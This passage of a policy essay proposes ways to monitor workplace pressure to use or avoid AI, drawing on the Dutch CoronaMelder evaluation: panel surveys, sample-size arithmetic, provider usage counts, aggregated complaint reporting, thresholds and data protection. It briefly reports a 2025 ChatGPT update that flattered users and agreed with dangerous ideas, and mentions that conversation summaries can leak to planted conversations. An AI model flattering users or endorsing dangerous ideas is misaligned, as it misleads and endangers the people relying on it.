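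The third substitute is a comparison question about something familiar. If 60 percent of workers feel obliged to use their company's scheduling software and 20 percent feel obliged to use AI, the 20 percent looks less alarming than it would alone. A rise from 20 to 40 percent within a year, while the figure for scheduling software stayed the same, would be harder to dismiss. Nobody asked such a question about CoronaMelder, so it is unclear how the 21 percent who felt obliged to use it compares with the share who feel obliged to perform ordinary civic duties such as voting.

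### Asking the same people again

The Dutch panel's organisers drew addresses from the population register, so people could not sign themselves up. They lent equipment to households without a computer or broadband, sent two reminders, and paid €7.50 for a half-hour questionnaire. A survey about AI would need at least as much effort. In a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Health Foundation, a fifth of respondents had no smartphone and 14 percent had no broadband. A monitor should also offer paper questionnaires or face-to-face interviews, in several languages, since the available surveys of AI use largely miss people who do not speak the country's main language.

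Surveying the same people repeatedly shows how many changed their minds in each direction, while separate surveys of different people show only the net change. Between January and March 2021, the share of the panel that felt obliged to use CoronaMelder fell from 24.9 to 21.1 percent. The published test result implies that about 113 people had stopped feeling obliged and about 60 had started, a net fall of 53. With such a panel, a researcher could ask the 60 what had changed for them.

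Panels also lose members over time. The study had included more than 2,000 households, but the researchers invited people to the fourth round only if they had completed the third, and 1,368 finished it. A panel on AI would have to run for years, so its organisers would need to keep recruiting new members.

#### How many people does it take?

The size of a sample depends on how common the effect is and how precisely the monitor wants to know it. For a simple random sample, the usual formula at 95 percent confidence is:

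n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

In the Dutch panel, 12 people, or 0.9 percent of respondents, named an employer or client as the source of their obligation. Only 624 respondents mainly did paid work, so if all 12 were among them, they made up 1.9 percent of workers. A planning figure of 1.7 percent is therefore reasonable. To estimate a share of that size to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence, a monitor needs about 2,600 workers (1.96² × 0.017 × 0.983 / 0.005²).

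Polls suggest that pressure to use AI may be more common than this. In one, 6 percent of workers said their employer required it, and in another, 21 percent of people in corporate computer jobs said the same.

| Share affected | Workers needed for ±0.5 points | Workers needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1,370 | 340 |
| 1.7% | 2,570 | 640 |
| 6% | 8,670 | 2,170 |
| 21% | 25,490 | 6,370 |

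A margin of error of half a point is worth paying for when the share is under 2 percent, because a full point either way would make the result nearly useless. If the share is 21 percent, a margin of two points would be enough, and that takes a sample of 1,600 workers.

Measuring small groups with the same precision requires a much larger sample. Suppose temporary workers make up a tenth of the workforce. A random sample would need about 26,000 workers to include 2,600 of them. The monitor could instead oversample, which means deliberately recruiting more people from the group and giving each of them less weight in the overall figures. It would start with 2,600 workers, of whom about 260 are temporary, and recruit another 2,300 temporary workers, for a total of 4,900. Oversampling works only if a register shows who belongs to the group, and people who work informally or have recently arrived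 in the country are difficult to identify this way. Non-response and weighting increase all these numbers.

Another difficulty is that the nurse may not admit to breaking a rule. Survey researchers can protect such people by having each respondent toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A single "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person uses AI, but the total still gives an estimate. If 60 percent of respondents say "yes", about 20 percent secretly use AI, because about half had to say "yes" and a fifth of the others did so truthfully. At 20 percent, however, the method needs six times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

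Fewer than half of the Dutch respondents mainly did paid work, so a general panel would need about 5,600 members to include 2,600 workers. The CoronaMelder questionnaire took eight minutes, for which each respondent would receive €2 at the panel's rate. Four rounds a year would cost about €45,000 in payments to respondents. Recruitment, equipment and staff would cost much more, but a government could avoid most of these costs by adding a few questions to a labour survey that its statistics office already runs.

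### Counting use without reading conversations

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember, but providers' records could directly show some of the pressure to use AI. At the Chinese company with the target of 200 queries, 12 percent of users in one period sent exactly 200, which would be very unlikely if people were choosing freely. Each month, a provider could look for similar spikes among business accounts and report how many organisations in each industry show one. It could do this by counting queries without reading them.

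The claims handler's company would add one to the insurance industry's total, so the monitor would learn that quotas seemed to be common among insurers, but not the company's name. A sudden fall in use across an organisation might indicate a new ban or a change of supplier. The monitor would learn nothing from the nurse's conversations, because her private account looks like anyone else's.

Companies would probably stop supplying such figures if the results embarrassed them, so a law would have to require it. The EU already gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, and legislators could extend that right to AI assistants. Providers would probably object that the totals reveal trade secrets, such as how many insurers are their customers. This objection has some merit for small markets, but the monitor could publish broad ranges and keep exact numbers confidential.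 A provider that still refused would have to justify withholding each figure, and the regulator would publish the reasons. A blanket claim of secrecy would be hard to defend because the questions do not cover how the provider built its model.

Counts also protect privacy better than summaries of conversations. Researchers have shown that such summaries can leak details to someone who plants conversations of their own. So that no one can recognise a single firm, the provider could report only totals that cover a minimum number of organisations and users, much as OpenAI's secure system does.

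The harder objection is capture. A monitor that depends on a company's data may avoid questions the company dislikes, and cannot easily check the answers. Some safeguards are available:

- The monitor decides what to count, and public money or a levy on all large providers pays for the work.
- The law allows the monitor to create invented customers. If 150 test accounts at a fictitious insurer all send exactly 200 queries, the provider's total for insurers should rise by one.
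- The panel continues whatever the providers do, so a company that withdraws its data cannot end the monitoring.

None of these has a track record with contact-tracing apps. The Dutch evaluators came closest to the last one by using surveys that did not depend on the app's data.

### From single complaints to a pattern

When the panel finds that 3 percent of workers face penalties over AI, it cannot show where most of them work. Reports from the public can help identify those workplaces. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) proposes a general method in which people affected by an AI system report what happened to them, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain results lead to action. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

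Dai and colleagues based their idea for monitoring AI partly on VAERS, the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. A single report of a heart problem after vaccination proves little, since some people develop heart problems anyway, so VAERS staff look for problems that people report more often than expected. Doctors first noticed that heart inflammation seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the VAERS reports showed that the added risk was largely confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argued that a routine breakdown by age and sex could have shown this sooner.

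Dai and colleagues contrasted VAERS with the complaints database of the American consumer finance agency, the CFPB. The agency forwards each complaint to the bank, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the database, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had followed from them. The Dutch line for reporting misuse of CoronaMelder worked like the CFPB's. Staff passed each case to an inspectorate, and nobody looked for patterns. The line also received far too few reports to show any.

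Users sometimes monitor AI's side effects informally. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with dangerous ideas. So many people posted examples on social media that the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues pointed out that this kind of monitoring works only for problems that make popular posts. A monthly quota at an insurance company would not make a popular post, and the claims handler might lose her job for posting about it.

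#### Who should run it

Dai and colleagues distinguished three possible administrators of a reporting system: the AI's provider, an organisation that uses the AI, and an outsider. Few employees would report pressure at work to an employer who was applying it, and the provider could do little about a customer's staff rules. Among outsiders, the labour inspectorate is the obvious choice because it can visit employers. Unions could pass on the complaints they already receive, as they did when Dutch employers told staff to switch CoronaMelder off.

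The inspectorate would have to agree to the role early. Two weeks before the CoronaMelder law took effect, Dutch officials were still arguing about who should write up serious cases. Public funding would also help, because Dai and colleagues found that many independent schemes depend on charitable foundations and close when the money runs out. But an official body may be too passive. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited the Open Rights Group, a campaign group that accused Britain's data protection regulator of failing to act on minor breaches in the pandemic and leaving the work to the press and civil society. Unions and researchers should therefore receive the anonymised reports too.

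The claims handler would fill in a short form, online or by phone, giving her industry, her type of contract, the size of her employer, what the employer demands and what happens to people who refuse. She would name the AI product if she knew it. The administrator would add her to the count for insurers and, if she agreed, pass her case to an inspector. The form would also have to accept the nurse's complaint.

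#### Reading the reports

Reports can show where a problem is concentrated, given an assumption about who reports, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many affected people stay silent. Suppose call-centre staff are 10 percent of workers but file 30 percent of the reports, three times their share. If the monitor assumes that call-centre staff under pressure are at most twice as likely to report it as other workers under pressure, then call-centre staff must face pressure at least 1.5 times as often as the average worker. The panel can test the assumption by asking people under pressure whether they reported it. The panel would also show whether anyone had heard of the line, which the Dutch ministry left out of its publicity campaign.

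A monitor who checks the reports every month must also avoid false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Dai and colleagues describe a sequential test, which limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the monitor checks.

A rival company or angry users might flood the reporting line with false reports. Dai and colleagues considered this a serious concern and suggested checking a selection of reports. If the line receives 200 reports about one industry, staff could follow up on 50 chosen at random, for example by asking for the memo that set the quota. If 30 prove genuine, about 120 of the 200 probably are, with a margin of about 24 either way. Employers should not be penalized on the basis of reports alone, so a flood of false ones would mostly waste inspectors' time. A new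 line is more likely to receive too few reports than a flood of false ones.

Two schemes show that collected reports can have an effect. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which YouTube videos they regretted seeing. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, is closer to the workplace case. Drivers used its figures to organise, and Dai and colleagues credited the figures with a direct effect on legislation.

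### A number that obliges someone to respond

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that governments work with public health experts and local communities to set targets when they first deploy a technology. The Dutch government had set none for CoronaMelder. A threshold for AI could require a named official to respond, and would not have to stop a product.

Suppose a parliament set a threshold of 5 percent for the share of workers who would lose pay, a promotion or their job for refusing to use AI. In a sample of 2,600 workers, a result of 5 percent has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the true share might be just over 4 percent. Parliament could therefore start with a mild duty. If the estimate reached 5 percent, the labour minister would have eight weeks to explain in writing what the government would do. If it reached about 6 percent, where even the lower end of the margin is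 above 5, the labour inspectorate would have to inspect the industries where workers face the most pressure to use AI. It could use the reports and the usage totals to decide where to start.

The choice of 5 percent is political, and a government might prefer 2 or 10. A second threshold should cover the opposite effect, measured, for example, by the share of workers who hide their use of AI. A high figure across hospitals would not force the nurse's hospital to lift its ban, but it could lead the health ministry to offer hospitals an assistant that meets their privacy rules.

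One of the Dutch minister's indicators for CoronaMelder could improve when things got worse. The number of reports would have a similar flaw, because it falls when workers are afraid to report or have forgotten that the reporting line exists. The threshold should therefore apply to the panel's estimate.

### Publishing on fixed dates

On 28 May 2021 the Dutch government published the evaluation of CoronaMelder with a three-page summary and several of the underlying studies, including the 118-page report on the panel (Ebbers and colleagues). But the minister's letter to parliament that day did not mention the feeling of obligation.

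Publishing in a different order might have prevented this, though more openness would not have. The researchers could send their own summary to parliament on a fixed date, and the minister could respond a few weeks later. Members would then read about the claims handlers before they read why the government was not worried. Fixed dates also prevent a ministry from holding back a bad result until after an election, or a company from publishing only when the figures are good. Anthropic and OpenAI choose when to publish their studies.

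The monitor should also publish a draft of each questionnaire for comment. If the Dutch researchers had done this, someone from a union could have suggested the missing question about switching the app off. Most questions should stay the same from one survey to the next so that the results can show trends, but each survey should leave room for a few new ones.

AI products change faster than the app did, so a survey result may describe a version that no longer exists. Quarterly results would still be useful for tracking pressure at work, because managers' rules change more slowly than models. For effects that depend on the model, such as the flattery of April 2025, usage data and reports would be much faster than any panel.

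### Protecting the people who answered

The monitoring system would hold sensitive data. It would record, for example, that a particular nurse breaks her hospital's rules or that a particular claims handler has complained about her manager. Employers, police and lawyers might all want to see this, and the apps showed that a general law can override a promise to keep data private. An act of parliament would have to protect the data and take precedence over ordinary police powers and court orders for evidence. The Mainz case shows that the staff who hold the data must also know the law and be willing to refuse a request.

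The act could allow the data to be used only for monitoring and for cases that a person has asked an inspector to pursue. It should also bar AI providers from using the answers for marketing or for training their models. The statisticians would keep names and answers in separate files, and inspectors would see only the reports that people had agreed to share. If a published table shows one complaint from a firm with nine employees, the owner can probably guess who made it, so the monitor would have to group small firms together.

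Deleting everything quickly would be safest for the people surveyed, but it would prevent later research, as it did with TraceTogether. A monitor could delete names and contact details soon after each round, except for current panel members, and keep the anonymous answers for later research. Someone who knows a worker's job, town and age might still recognise that worker's answers, so researchers should have to use the data on the statistics office's own computers and take away only results for groups.
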